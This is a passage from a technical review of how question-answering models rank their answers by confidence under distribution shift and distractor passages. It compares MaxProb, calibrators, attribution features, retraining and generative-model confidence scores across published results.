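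Even a perfect detector would not have solved the problem, because knowing each question's source can't raise accuracy above the reader's 81% on SQuAD. With the answers within each group in random order, its AURC would be about 25.5, worse than both MaxProb and the actual detector. The actual detector probably did better on AURC because its inputs included the softmax probabilities, so its mistakes about the source carried some information about correctness.

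A score based only on familiarity can't identify the unfamiliar questions the reader gets right or the familiar ones it gets wrong.

Heng and Soh found the same weakness in scores that measure how far an input's vector inside a network lies from the vectors of the training examples. One score compares the input's vector with the average vector of each class, and another uses the distance to its nearest neighbours. For a classifier tested on shifted Amazon product reviews, AURC was 22.2 with the first score and 21.3 with the second, compared with 13.9 with MaxProb.

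Their own scores keep the distances but split the training examples into those the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. For nearest neighbours, the score is

$$s(x) = \log v_k(x) - \log u_k(x)$$

where $u_k$ is the distance to the *k*-th nearest right example and $v_k$ the distance to the *k*-th nearest wrong one. An input close to past successes and far from past mistakes gets a high score. This change lowered AURC on the reviews from 21.3 to 14.2, still no better than MaxProb. The best combination, which added a similar distance score to MaxProb, reached 13.6.

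The gains on photographs were much larger. For one image classifier, average AURC over four test sets fell from 11.5 with MaxProb to 6.4 with the best combination. The margin between the top two logits alone lowered it to 7.4, so most of the gain did not depend on distances.

Heng and Soh did not test extractive readers, so neither result is much evidence about them. The top two spans in a passage often overlap, like "gravity" and "under gravity", so the margin between them may reflect only uncertainty about where the answer begins. A question's nearest neighbours might also depend mostly on which dataset it came from, as the averaged vectors did in the plot by Zhang and colleagues.

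### Checking every part of the question

A distractor must differ from the question in at least one detail, or it would answer the question. Chen and Durrett built a reader to find this difference by matching parts of the question to parts of the passage.

1. A program splits the question and the passage into verbs and their arguments, such as who did something and when. It links these into a graph and also connects expressions that refer to the same thing, such as "Super Bowl 50" and "the game".
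2. BERT computes a vector for each part. The score of a match between question part *q* and passage part *c* is the dot product of their vectors, *S*(*q*, *c*).
3. A search looks for the set of matches with the highest total score. Neighbouring parts of the question must match parts at most three links apart in the passage, which makes it harder to combine a name from one sentence with a date from an unrelated one.
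4. The part that contains the question word, such as "what city", points to a sentence in the passage, and an ordinary BERT reader extracts the answer from that sentence.

Confidence comes from the worst match. If *a* is the chosen set of matches and $S_{\max}$ is the highest score of any possible match for that question and passage, the *worst alignment gap* is

$$g = \max_{(q,c) \in a} \left( S_{\max} - S(q,c) \right)$$

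A smaller gap means higher confidence. (The formula in the paper has a minimum, but the text describes the largest gap.) Subtracting from $S_{\max}$ makes confidence comparable across questions, whose raw scores vary in scale.

Take the earlier question about Tesla's move in 1880 and its distractor about Chicago, with invented scores.

| Part of the question | Match in the original passage | Score | Match in the distractor | Score |
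|---|---|---|---|---|
| What city | Prague | 5 | the city of Chicago | 9 |
| Tesla | him | 7 | Tadakatsu | 2 |
| move | leave | 5 | moved | 10 |
| in 1880 | in January 1880 | 8 | in 1881 | 6 |
| Total | | 25 | | 27 |

The system answers "Chicago" because the distractor has the higher total. Its close matches for "move" and "what city" outweigh its bad match for "Tesla". A confidence score based on the total would not reflect that bad match, but the worst gap does, at 10 − 2 = 8. Without the distractor, the system would answer "Prague" with a worst gap of only 8 − 5 = 3. Ranking by worst gap therefore correctly places "Prague" well above "Chicago".

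Chen and Durrett also tried a strict rule, under which a part of the question that contains a name can match only a part of the passage with exactly the same name. The system abstains if it finds no permitted set of matches. With this rule, it answered 60% of the questions on altered passages with an F1 of 71.4%, compared with 62.8% when it answered every question without it. Ranking by the worst gap gave a higher F1 than the rule at the same coverage. Some of the rule's gain may come from changed answers, since forbidding a false match can lead the system to the right sentence.

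This system never trained on distractors, so its result is more promising than that of a calibrator fitted to them. However, it scored 84.5% F1 on ordinary SQuAD, about three points below the standard BERT reader, and it can't handle questions that the program fails to parse. Its match scores for verbs were also unreliable, because verbs that merely looked alike scored high. It may therefore miss distractors that replace a word with its opposite but leave the names unchanged.

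### Measuring which words an answer depends on

Ye and Durrett looked for the same kind of evidence without changing the reader. They used LIME, a general method for explaining a single prediction, which works by hiding words. For each question, they made 2,048 copies of the input with different random words masked, ran the reader on each copy and recorded the probability of its original answer. They then fitted a linear approximation to these probabilities:

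$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if word *i* is visible and 0 if it is masked. The weight $\phi_i$ is the word's *attribution*, roughly how much unmasking the word raises the probability of the answer.

Next, they added up the attributions by part of speech, separately for the question, the passage and the answer, so that one feature is the total attribution of proper nouns in the question. They then trained a random forest on 500 labelled examples from the target dataset, using these totals, simple features based on the parts of speech themselves, and the seven numbers from Kamath and colleagues.

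The table gives F1 on the most confident quarter of answers.

| Features | Altered SQuAD | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb only | 72.4% | 82.1% | 79.7% |
| Seven numbers from Kamath and colleagues | 81.4% | 82.1% | 80.8% |
| The same, plus parts of speech | 82.9% | 84.2% | 80.3% |
| The same, plus attributions | 92.3% | 85.4% | 82.6% |

On altered passages, using the attributions to rank answers raised F1 in the top quarter to about the reader's overall level on ordinary SQuAD. Most distractors change a name, so a reader whose answer depends on the name in the question has probably chosen the right sentence. TriviaQA has no such systematic distractors, and the top probability was the most useful feature there.

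*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026), a study of biomedical questions, is relevant here.

The study found that a language model's confidence had an AUROC of about 0.5 on very hard questions, and it argues that corrections can't work in that case if they assume the confidence scores carry some signal. That conclusion applies to methods that start from the existing ranking. On altered SQuAD, MaxProb also ranked answers at close to chance, but the attributions added information that MaxProb lacked.

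The figures for altered SQuAD may be somewhat too high. Many of the altered passages share a question, and Ye and Durrett describe their splits only as random. If they did not keep versions of the same question together, roughly 30% of the test passages had a near-copy among the 500 training examples. A forest could then partly identify a question by its passage length and predict the same result the reader got on the near-copy. This might help explain why the seven numbers did so much better than MaxProb here, while similar features were almost useless in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

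The attribution calibrator's other drawback is that it needs 2,048 runs per question, about 70 times as many as the dropout method. With only 100 labelled examples, though, it still beat MaxProb on all three datasets, whereas the seven-number calibrator did worse than MaxProb on TriviaQA and HotpotQA.

### Retraining the reader on target examples

Someone with 500 labelled examples and access to the reader can also train the reader further on those examples. Ye and Durrett compared this with their calibrator, ranking the retrained reader's answers by plain MaxProb. The "area" column gives average F1 over all coverage levels. The last column is calculated from the two before it, treating F1 as accuracy, and gives the share of the distance from a random order to the best possible order that each method covered.

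| Test data | Method | F1 on all questions | Area | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered SQuAD | MaxProb | 68.0% | 70.9 | 11% |
| | Attribution calibrator | 68.0% | 83.9 | 61% |
| | Retrained reader | 84.3% | 92.7 | 58% |
| TriviaQA | MaxProb | 62.1% | 76.7 | 49% |
| | Attribution calibrator | 62.1% | 78.7 | 56% |
| | Retrained reader | 64.0% | 77.6 | 48% |
| HotpotQA | MaxProb | 66.3% | 75.7 | 34% |
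| | Attribution calibrator | 66.3% | 78.2 | 44% |
| | Retrained reader | 70.8% | 82.5 | 48% |

(The paper's own comparison with retraining gives the calibrator an area of 82.9 on altered SQuAD. That matches its result for a variant based on a different attribution method, so the 83.9 from the main results is probably the right figure.)

On altered SQuAD, retraining gave the larger area because the reader got many more questions right. It also repaired the ranking about as well as the calibrator did. The retrained reader no longer gives these distractors the highest scores, so MaxProb becomes informative again. Any overlap between training and test questions would favour retraining even more, because the reader would have been trained on the answers. The repair may also be narrow, since an older reader that Jia and Liang retrained on distractors failed again when they moved the distractor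 and changed the fake answers.

Retraining helped much less on TriviaQA, where the calibrator did slightly better. On the mixtures of Kamath and colleagues, a calibrator trained on target data had an AURC of 17.87, worse than the 16.35 for retraining. However, the calibrator's AURC was only 8.2 points above that of the best possible ordering of its reader's answers, compared with about 10.1 points for retraining.

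### A comparison in which almost nothing beat MaxProb

Varshney and colleagues tested several of these methods on 17 datasets, covering question answering, detecting duplicate questions, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They concluded that none consistently and considerably outperformed MaxProb. Their AURC results for question answering, with a BERT reader trained on SQuAD, were as follows (lower is better):

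| Confidence score | SQuAD | Unfamiliar datasets | Adversarial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 6.71 | 46.73 | 33.69 |
| Dropout, 10 passes | 6.06 | 44.56 | 33.34 |
| Dropout, 30 passes | 6.00 | 44.35 | 33.05 |
| Seven-number calibrator | 6.15 | 45.93 | 33.27 |
| Calibrator that reads the full text | 14.72 | 60.31 | 47.87 |

Dropout and the seven-number calibrator beat MaxProb slightly in every column. They sometimes did worse than MaxProb on the other two tasks. On duplicate questions, for example, dropout lowered AURC from 31.7 to 23.6 on an unfamiliar dataset but raised it from 60.9 to 62.5 on adversarial ones.

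The calibrator's small gain is compatible with the larger one that Kamath and colleagues found. Varshney and colleagues trained their calibrators only on SQuAD and tested on each source separately, so there was no misordering between sources to correct. Kamath and colleagues also found that their calibrator had almost no advantage over MaxProb on unmixed data. Dropout, by contrast, lowered AURC on the unfamiliar datasets by 2.4 points, about as much as on Kamath's mixtures, which suggests that averaging also improves the order within a source. But AURC also depends on accuracy, and averaging may have changed some of the answers.

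The calibrator that reads the full text is a BERT model trained to predict from the input whether the reader will answer correctly. Its AURC of 60.31 is about what a random order would give if the reader used by Varshney and colleagues was about as accurate on unfamiliar data as Kamath's, which got 61% of such questions wrong. Varshney and colleagues suggest that questions the reader gets right do not differ much in their text from those it gets wrong. A similar calibrator beat the baseline in experiments by Zhang and colleagues, but that baseline was the weaker sum of logits. Their training data also mixed two datasets of different difficulty, so recognising which dataset a question came from already helped.

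### When a repair carries over to new data

A calibrator learns how often the reader is right for each combination of features. It ranks answers well on new data if each combination has the same accuracy there as in the training data. Ranking by MaxProb depends on the same condition, with MaxProb as the only feature. Adding features can make the relationship with accuracy more stable, as passage length does when long passages are harder everywhere, but each added feature may also predict accuracy only in the training data.

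For example, Kamath and colleagues tried question length as a calibrator feature, along with word overlap between question and passage, and found no improvement. They suggest that a long SQuAD question is easier because it offers more words to match with the passage, while a long HotpotQA question may join two conditions that a SQuAD-trained reader can't handle. A calibrator that learned the SQuAD pattern would give too much confidence to the hardest HotpotQA questions.

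Varshney and colleagues give another example, using sentence pairs taken from dialogues. The classifier's accuracy on these pairs varied with the label it predicted, from 94% for one label to 76% for another. A calibrator that used the predicted label almost halved AURC on familiar data, from 7.36 to 3.88. It lowered AURC only from 53.59 to 52.35 on unfamiliar data, and raised AURC on adversarial data.

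Kamath and colleagues' calibrators improved on MaxProb for every pairing of training and test datasets, and improved more when the two datasets were similar. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use web text, helped each other most. No other dataset helped much with HotpotQA, where questions are hard because they require combining facts, a difficulty that passage length does little to predict.

Ye and Durrett tested how well their methods transfer between natural and adversarial data. Each method in the table was trained on 500 examples from the dataset in the first column. The figures are average F1 over all coverage levels on the dataset in the second column.

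| Trained on | Tested on | MaxProb (no training) | Seven-number calibrator | Attribution calibrator | Retrained reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | HotpotQA | 75.7 | 76.7 | 77.0 | 77.2 |
| HotpotQA | TriviaQA | 76.7 | 77.0 | 77.9 | 74.0 |
| TriviaQA | Altered SQuAD | 70.9 | 70.5 | 69.3 | 64.2 |
| HotpotQA | Altered SQuAD | 70.9 | 70.6 | 68.8 | 56.6 |
| Altered SQuAD | TriviaQA | 76.7 | 73.3 | 72.9 | 76.1 |
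| Altered SQuAD | HotpotQA | 75.7 | 75.1 | 71.4 | 65.8 |

Both calibrators transferred between the two natural datasets, but every method did worse than MaxProb when transferred to or from altered SQuAD. The attribution calibrator, which had done best with target examples, lost more than the simpler one in all four cases. Retraining on the wrong data sometimes hurt performance much more, because it can change the answers as well as their order.

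The attribution calibrator did carry over to distractors in another of their experiments, where it was trained on a mixture of ordinary SQuAD and TriviaQA and tested on an even mix of ordinary and altered SQuAD. Its area was 90.9, compared with 85.0 for MaxProb and 85.6 for the seven-number calibrator. It reached 91.7 when HotpotQA replaced TriviaQA.

A calibrator that perfectly separated altered passages from ordinary ones but ordered answers randomly within each group would score only about 88.5, so this one must also have ordered answers well within at least one group. The ordinary SQuAD questions in its training data are a likely reason for the difference. Altered passages keep SQuAD's questions, so a calibrator trained on which words the reader uses when it answers such questions correctly may detect when that pattern is missing. But the result doesn't show how well it ranked answers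 within the altered group.

The worst-match score depends less on examples of the shift. It relies on the assumption that a right answer should fit every part of the question, which follows from the task and should hold for news articles as well as altered encyclopedia paragraphs. It can still fail if the match scores become unreliable on new text, or if the passage spreads the evidence over sentences that the program can't connect.

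Good results on familiar data are a weak guide to which method to choose. In *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift*, MaxProb from a BERT-style model detected errors with an AUROC of 0.922 on familiar text, but only 0.633 on news and 0.615 on tweets. For a second model, the confidence score that worked best on familiar text was not the best on either news or tweets. A threshold set on familiar data may not work on new data either. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) fits a calibrator on TriviaQA, applies it unchanged to Natural Questions, and notes that the error rate is not guaranteed once the dataset changes. With a few hundred labelled answers from the new source, one could check both the ranking and the threshold directly, then use the same answers to train a calibrator.

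## Whether language models that generate answers rank them better

The language models that have overtaken extractive readers write an answer one token at a time instead of selecting a span. They also assign the answer a probability, which a system can compare with a threshold. But this probability differs from MaxProb and can rank answers incorrectly for different reasons.

### The probability of a written answer

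At each step, the model applies softmax to its whole vocabulary, which has about 256,000 tokens in Gemma 2. The probability of an answer *y* with *n* tokens, given the input *x*, is the product

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A generative model takes the passage as input, but a longer passage adds no candidates to its softmax. The model can also write that the passage doesn't contain the answer, whereas a basic extractive reader has to divide all its probability among spans. Both differences make scores from different passages easier to compare (premise 1). However, a generative model's score also depends on the answer's length and wording.

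A one-token answer with a probability of 0.6 scores about the same as a five-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9, because 0.9 multiplied by itself five times is 0.59. Many researchers therefore use the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

$$c_{\text{geo}} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

This gives 0.6 and 0.9, which isn't always an improvement. If one wrong token ruins the answer, the five-token answer has only a 59% chance of being right.

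A generative model can split its probability among different phrasings of the same answer. Suppose a model is certain that the answer is gravity, but gives "gravity" a probability of 0.5, "the force of gravity" 0.3 and "it is gravity" 0.2. Its top answer then ranks below an answer to another question that has only one natural phrasing and a probability of 0.7, even though the model is less sure of that answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) avoids this by measuring confidence over meanings. It samples several answers, has a language model reduce each to a word such as "Paris", and uses the share of the most common word as the confidence. This confidence was well calibrated surprisingly often, but only for certain settings and types of question.

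Generating an answer doesn't ensure that a score corresponds to the same accuracy everywhere (premise 2), or that misleading text won't raise the probability of a wrong answer (premise 3). Even a new prompt can change the accuracy a score corresponds to. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* applied a threshold fitted with an ordinary prompt to answers from a prompt that asked for reasoning steps. Too many wrong answers passed the threshold, and refitting it cut the share of questions answered from 67.4% to 36.0%. The paper explains this by saying that reasoning lowers the probability of answers, even right ones. But that alone would make a fixed threshold withhold more answers, whereas this one withheld too few.

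*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) gives another reason to doubt premise 2. One version of its calibration method, which used token probabilities, had a low calibration error on familiar data but did worse than the raw probabilities after a shift between mathematics datasets. The paper suggests that the relationship between token probability and agreement among repeated answers varies between datasets.

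Reinforcement learning can also remove the main reason to expect a good ranking on familiar data, which is that cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. A reward for correct answers has a different optimum. Suppose that, on questions of a certain kind, one answer is right 60% of the time and another 40%. A model that gives the first answer with probability *p* and the second otherwise earns an expected reward of 0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 1, whereas cross-entropy is lowest at *p* = 0.6. A model trained to the reward's optimum would give each of its answers probability 1, so its probabilities couldn't rank them.

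### Answers given from memory

*Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA* (2026) tested four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on questions about technical documents and encyclopedia articles. Another language model wrote the questions, with answers copied from the text. The study is not a direct test of confidence in extractive answering, because its confidence score was the geometric mean of the token probabilities in answers that the models gave from memory, without the passage.

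When answering from memory, the models were right only 6% to 8% of the time, compared with 73% to 85% when they could use retrieved passages. AUROC for the answers from memory ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 when an answer counted as right if it contained the reference, and from 0.55 to 0.72 under a criterion based on F1. The ranking was therefore better than chance, but there were few right answers to rank highly. Even among the 3% of the Llama model's answers with the highest confidence, only 42% were right.

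Fine-tuning on the documents didn't improve the ranking. On the technical documents, Llama's AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.649, and to 0.602 after the researchers corrected a faulty prompt format. AUROC also fell for Gemma, from 0.726 to 0.676, and held steady for Qwen. The researchers cancelled fine-tuning for Mistral, the fourth model, because it damaged the model's general abilities.

The study also found that changing the softmax temperature reordered answers, sometimes substantially, with rank correlations between the old and new orders of 0.65 to 0.97. But a temperature of 0.5 never improved AUROC, and of thirteen comparisons, a temperature of 2 improved it in only five and a temperature of 5 in only four.

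These results are for answers given from memory, so they don't show how well token probabilities rank answers that a model reads from a passage. The low accuracy also makes the setting unusual, since a system with access to the passages would have little reason to use answers from memory.

### Extracting names from unfamiliar text

*Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* studies a task closer to extractive question answering, because its models extract names from the input text. Its main generative model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, writes the names and their types as a structured list. The researchers trained it on about 1,000 sentences from company filings, then tested it on filings, financial news and tweets. The table gives AUROC for separating right names from wrong ones.

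| Model | Confidence score | Filings | News | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | MaxProb | 0.922 | 0.633 | 0.615 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Geometric mean over the whole output | 0.839 | 0.661 | 0.626 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Geometric mean over the name's tokens | 0.801 | 0.690 | 0.721 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Agreement among five sampled outputs | 0.690 | 0.671 | 0.682 |

Of the generative model's three scores in the table, the probability of the whole output was the best on filings and the worst on news and tweets. The researchers attribute this to the brackets and labels that make up most of the output, which the model predicts with near certainty whatever the text. On tweets, the average probability of the whole output stayed above 0.9 even for wrong names.

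Those extra tokens can change the order only if their share of the output varies. If name tokens make up a share *s* of the output and have a geometric mean probability of *g*, and every other token has a probability of 1, the whole output scores $g^s$. When *s* is constant, this gives the same order as *g*. But an output with four name tokens out of ten and *g* = 0.8 scores 0.91, while one with a single name token out of ten and *g* = 0.5 scores 0.93, so the less certain name ranks higher. The score is also the same for every name in a sentence, so it can't rank those names against each other. This could matter more for the tweets, which contained about two names each, than for the filings, which contained about one per sentence.

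The researchers repeated the test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but trained it only once. AUROC for the whole-output score fell from 0.764 on filings to 0.637 on tweets. On tweets, all the scores they compared had AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.66, so the advantage of scoring only the name tokens almost disappeared. The model's ranking got worse even though its extracted names were nearly as accurate on tweets (44.9%) as on filings (47.7%).

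Agreement among samples was the most stable score for the smaller model, but it misranked the most confident answers. On both news and tweets, names with the highest agreement were less accurate than names with somewhat lower agreement, so a very high threshold would select the less accurate names.

The generative model had a higher AUROC on tweets, but that doesn't make it the better system. Its F1 on filings was 37%, compared with 70% for BERT, and about 95% of its sentences on tweets contained an error. No score could be used to pick out a large group of tweets that it had handled correctly.

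### Whether the order survives when the scores don't

Some researchers argue that a model's ranking holds up better under distribution shift than its calibration does. According to *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, Hu and colleagues (2026) observed that relative rankings remain more stable than absolute confidence, and their method, RAPCal, uses the rankings to recalibrate models on new data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) makes the same argument for a method by Li and Yang, which refits the confidence scale with as few as 50 labelled examples from the new source.

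Kamath and colleagues' extractive reader followed this pattern on unfamiliar questions. Its ranking of answers stayed stable within each source, but it didn't rank answers correctly when the sources were mixed.

*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, by She, Deng and colleagues, reports a case in which the ranking itself failed. They tested the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on medical multiple-choice questions and measured confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the top two options. On two standard sets, the model was 72.2% and 80.8% accurate, with AUROCs of 0.781 and 0.891. On specialist questions, accuracy fell to 14.8% and AUROC to 0.506. The paper's other tables give AUROCs of 0.45, and 0.391 for a sample of 200 questions, so the exact value is uncertain, but none of these figures indicates a useful ranking.

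Part of this failure may be unavoidable at such low accuracy. The specialist questions have ten options each. If the model reliably answered 5.3% of them and guessed at random on the rest, it would be right 14.8% of the time, and 64% of its right answers would be lucky guesses. No confidence score can distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so even a score that ranked every reliable answer above every guess would have an AUROC of only about 0.68.

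In this test, the model also chooses from a fixed list of answers without seeing a passage, so its confidence resembles a classifier's MaxProb more than the probability of a written answer. Because the shift was a large increase in difficulty, the result limits the claim that rankings stay stable but doesn't contradict it for milder shifts, where a model still answers many questions correctly.

### Training a model to rank its answers

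Yu and colleagues changed the training itself. Their method, Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), samples eight answers to each question. In addition to the usual reward for being right, each answer gets a reward of *q* if it is right and 1 − *q* if it is wrong, where *q* is the share of the other answers that agree with it. This is meant to make right answers repeat and wrong answers vary, so that agreement indicates correctness.

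The agreement reward needs to be combined with the usual reward. On its own, it reduced accuracy on HotpotQA to about 3%, because a model that is usually wrong can earn a high reward by giving many different wrong answers.

Yu and colleagues trained models on 10,000 HotpotQA questions without passages, then tested them on HotpotQA and three other datasets. They measured confidence by how little the meanings of 16 sampled answers varied. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 7B, with accuracy first and AUROC second. The middle column is for a model rewarded only for right answers.

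| Test data | Untrained | Correctness only | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (familiar) | 23.6%, 0.841 | 25.5%, 0.837 | 24.4%, 0.926 |
| TriviaQA | 50.2%, 0.828 | 50.7%, 0.824 | 49.1%, 0.909 |
| MS MARCO | 32.2%, 0.704 | 32.0%, 0.709 | 31.4%, 0.800 |
| Natural Questions | 26.8%, 0.777 | 27.1%, 0.759 | 26.6%, 0.835 |

CSR improved AUROC on all four datasets while accuracy barely changed, so the improvement came from ranking. Most of the improvement carried over to the unfamiliar datasets. Training on correctness alone had little effect on AUROC, so although such a reward favours certainty in theory, it did not ruin the ranking here.

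Yu and colleagues' grading may inflate these AUROCs. They counted a question as right if at least half of its 16 sampled answers were right. If right answers all share one meaning, such a question can't have a confidence below 0.18 on their scale, while a question counted as wrong can go down to 0.06. Agreement among the samples therefore predicts this label partly by definition. All three models in the table share this advantage, so it affects the absolute values more than the comparison. Because of this grading, the AUROCs also don't show how well confidence would rank single answers shown to users.

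Luo and colleagues trained for the ranking more directly with Reinforcement Learning for Selection Reward (RLSR). The model states its confidence in words, and RLSR ranks 1,536 answers by that confidence. The reward for a right answer is the weight that AURC gives to its position, and the penalty for a wrong answer is the same amount. A confident mistake therefore brings a much larger penalty than a hesitant one.

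Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA with RLSR, which lowered AURC from 0.60 to 0.44 on familiar data but only from 0.44 to 0.41 on six other datasets. Training on correctness alone lowered it to 0.56 on familiar data and raised it to 0.47 on the others. AURC also depends on accuracy, so these changes aren't all due to ranking. But accuracy on the most confident tenth of the familiar questions rose from 46.0% to 66.0% with RLSR, compared with 45.5% after training on correctness alone.

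The researchers then set a target of 75% accuracy on medical exam questions. Their models got 57% to 59% of these questions right overall. The RLSR model reached 78.9% accuracy on the test set but answered only 3.0% of the questions, or about 38, which is too few to measure the accuracy precisely. The model trained to state calibrated confidence answered about 18 and got 72.2% right.

Low calibration error still does not ensure that confidence ranks answers well in this setting. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics to report confidence before and after reasoning, then tested them on science and trivia questions. Some competing methods had low calibration error on the new data but predicted mistakes poorly.

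### Distracting and contradictory passages

A capable language model may resist distractors that fooled BERT but still rank some of its remaining errors above correct answers. Contradictory text can also mislead a model, even if it resembles the question less closely than Jia and Liang's distractors do. *NAACL* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper named after its noise-aware calibration method, tested the confidence that models stated when answering with retrieved passages on four benchmarks. Contradictory or irrelevant passages tended to make the models overconfident.

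Premise 3 predicts this kind of failure, but overconfidence alone doesn't show that a model ranks answers badly. Showing that would require comparing right and wrong answers under the same kind of interference, and then questions with and without it.

Luo and colleagues' HotpotQA experiment is closer to such a comparison, because their version of the dataset includes questions with incomplete or distracting evidence. When the model was trained on correctness alone, its accuracy on familiar questions was only slightly higher for the most confident tenth (45.5%) than for the most confident half (41.8%). With RLSR, the figures were 66.0% and 57.2%. But the results combine two versions of HotpotQA, and missing evidence may have caused as many errors as distracting evidence.

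*CaliDist* (2026) adds distracting text to a model's prompt, measures how much the prediction and its uncertainty change, and lowers confidence when the prediction is unstable. It applies this method to classification and aims to improve calibration. When a model answers questions from a passage, the method could catch answers that an added distractor easily displaces, but it could miss a wrong answer that stays stable because the passage already contains a stronger distractor.

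*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that choose from a list of options. Some tests added a distractor nearly identical to an existing option, and others removed the right option, so every choice was wrong. The paper's system predicts errors from several signals, including the total probability the model gives to valid option labels.

That total recovers some of the information that a softmax over the options discards. If the labels receive a combined probability of 0.3 and the top option has 0.27 of it, softmax over the options alone gives a confidence of 0.9, even though the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to other outputs. An extractive reader without a "no answer" candidate has no equivalent signal.

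The error rate exceeded its 10% target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests with thresholds on the learned score, and in 5 to 15 with thresholds on the top probability, fitted with the same statistical procedure. These tests covered several kinds of shift, so they don't isolate the effect of distractors or of the total label probability.

### Fewer errors and better-ranked errors

A more accurate model can be much more useful without ranking its answers any better. A model with 40% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.75 has an AUGRC of 0.24. Ranking its answers perfectly would lower the AUGRC to 0.18, but raising its accuracy to 80% with the same AUROC would lower it to 0.06.

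Higher accuracy can make the ranking worse if the model fixes the errors that were easiest to detect. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, with a confidence of 0.9 on all 60 right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, and 0.5 on the other 30 wrong ones. Its AUROC is 0.875. A better model gets those 30 questions right with a confidence of 0.9 but still makes the other 10 mistakes. Its accuracy is 90%, but every answer now has the same confidence, so AUROC falls to 0.5. The better model is still preferable, because it is 90% accurate on all 100 questions, while the older one is only 86% accurate on its 70 most confident answers.

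Results from larger models on the medical questions show that a model's accuracy can be only loosely related to how well it ranks its answers. In *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, five models rated their certainty from 1 to 5 on 200 questions from each set.

| Model | Standard exam: accuracy | AUROC | Specialist questions: accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.5% | 0.869 | 57.5% | 0.614 |
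| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.0% | 0.542 | 41.0% | 0.408 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 91.0% | 0.461 | 30.5% | 0.493 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.0% | 0.842 | 45.0% | 0.538 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 87.0% | 0.815 | 31.0% | 0.532 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the most accurate model on the standard exam but had one of the lowest AUROCs. But it made only eight mistakes there, so that AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.20. The specialist results are more precise, with margins of about 0.08. On those questions, Qwen3.7-Plus ranked its answers better than chance, DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked its answers slightly worse than chance, and the other three models were indistinguishable from chance. A five-point scale produces many ties, which pull AUROC towards 0.5. These models might rank answers better by token probability, but the researchers couldn't obtain those probabilities.

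Accuracy and ranking also trade off in Yu and colleagues' results for Llama. Averaged over the four datasets, AUROC was 0.767 after training on correctness alone and 0.834 with CSR, but AUGRC was almost the same, at 0.212 and 0.210. The first model's higher accuracy, 44.9% compared with 43.0%, offset its poorer ranking.

Differences in accuracy can also affect comparisons of calibration. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) compared language models with and without three adjustments for these differences. In 72% of 120 comparisons, at least one adjustment changed which model appeared better calibrated.

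Luo and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing three versions of Qwen2.5 7B only on questions that all three got right or all three got wrong. The version trained on correctness alone had an average confidence of 1.00 on right answers and 0.98 on wrong ones. The version trained for calibration averaged 0.45 and 0.39, and the one trained with RLSR averaged 0.89 and 0.52. Accuracy can't explain these differences, because the models were right and wrong on the same questions. But the comparison leaves out questions that only some of the models got right, including any errors that better training had fixed.
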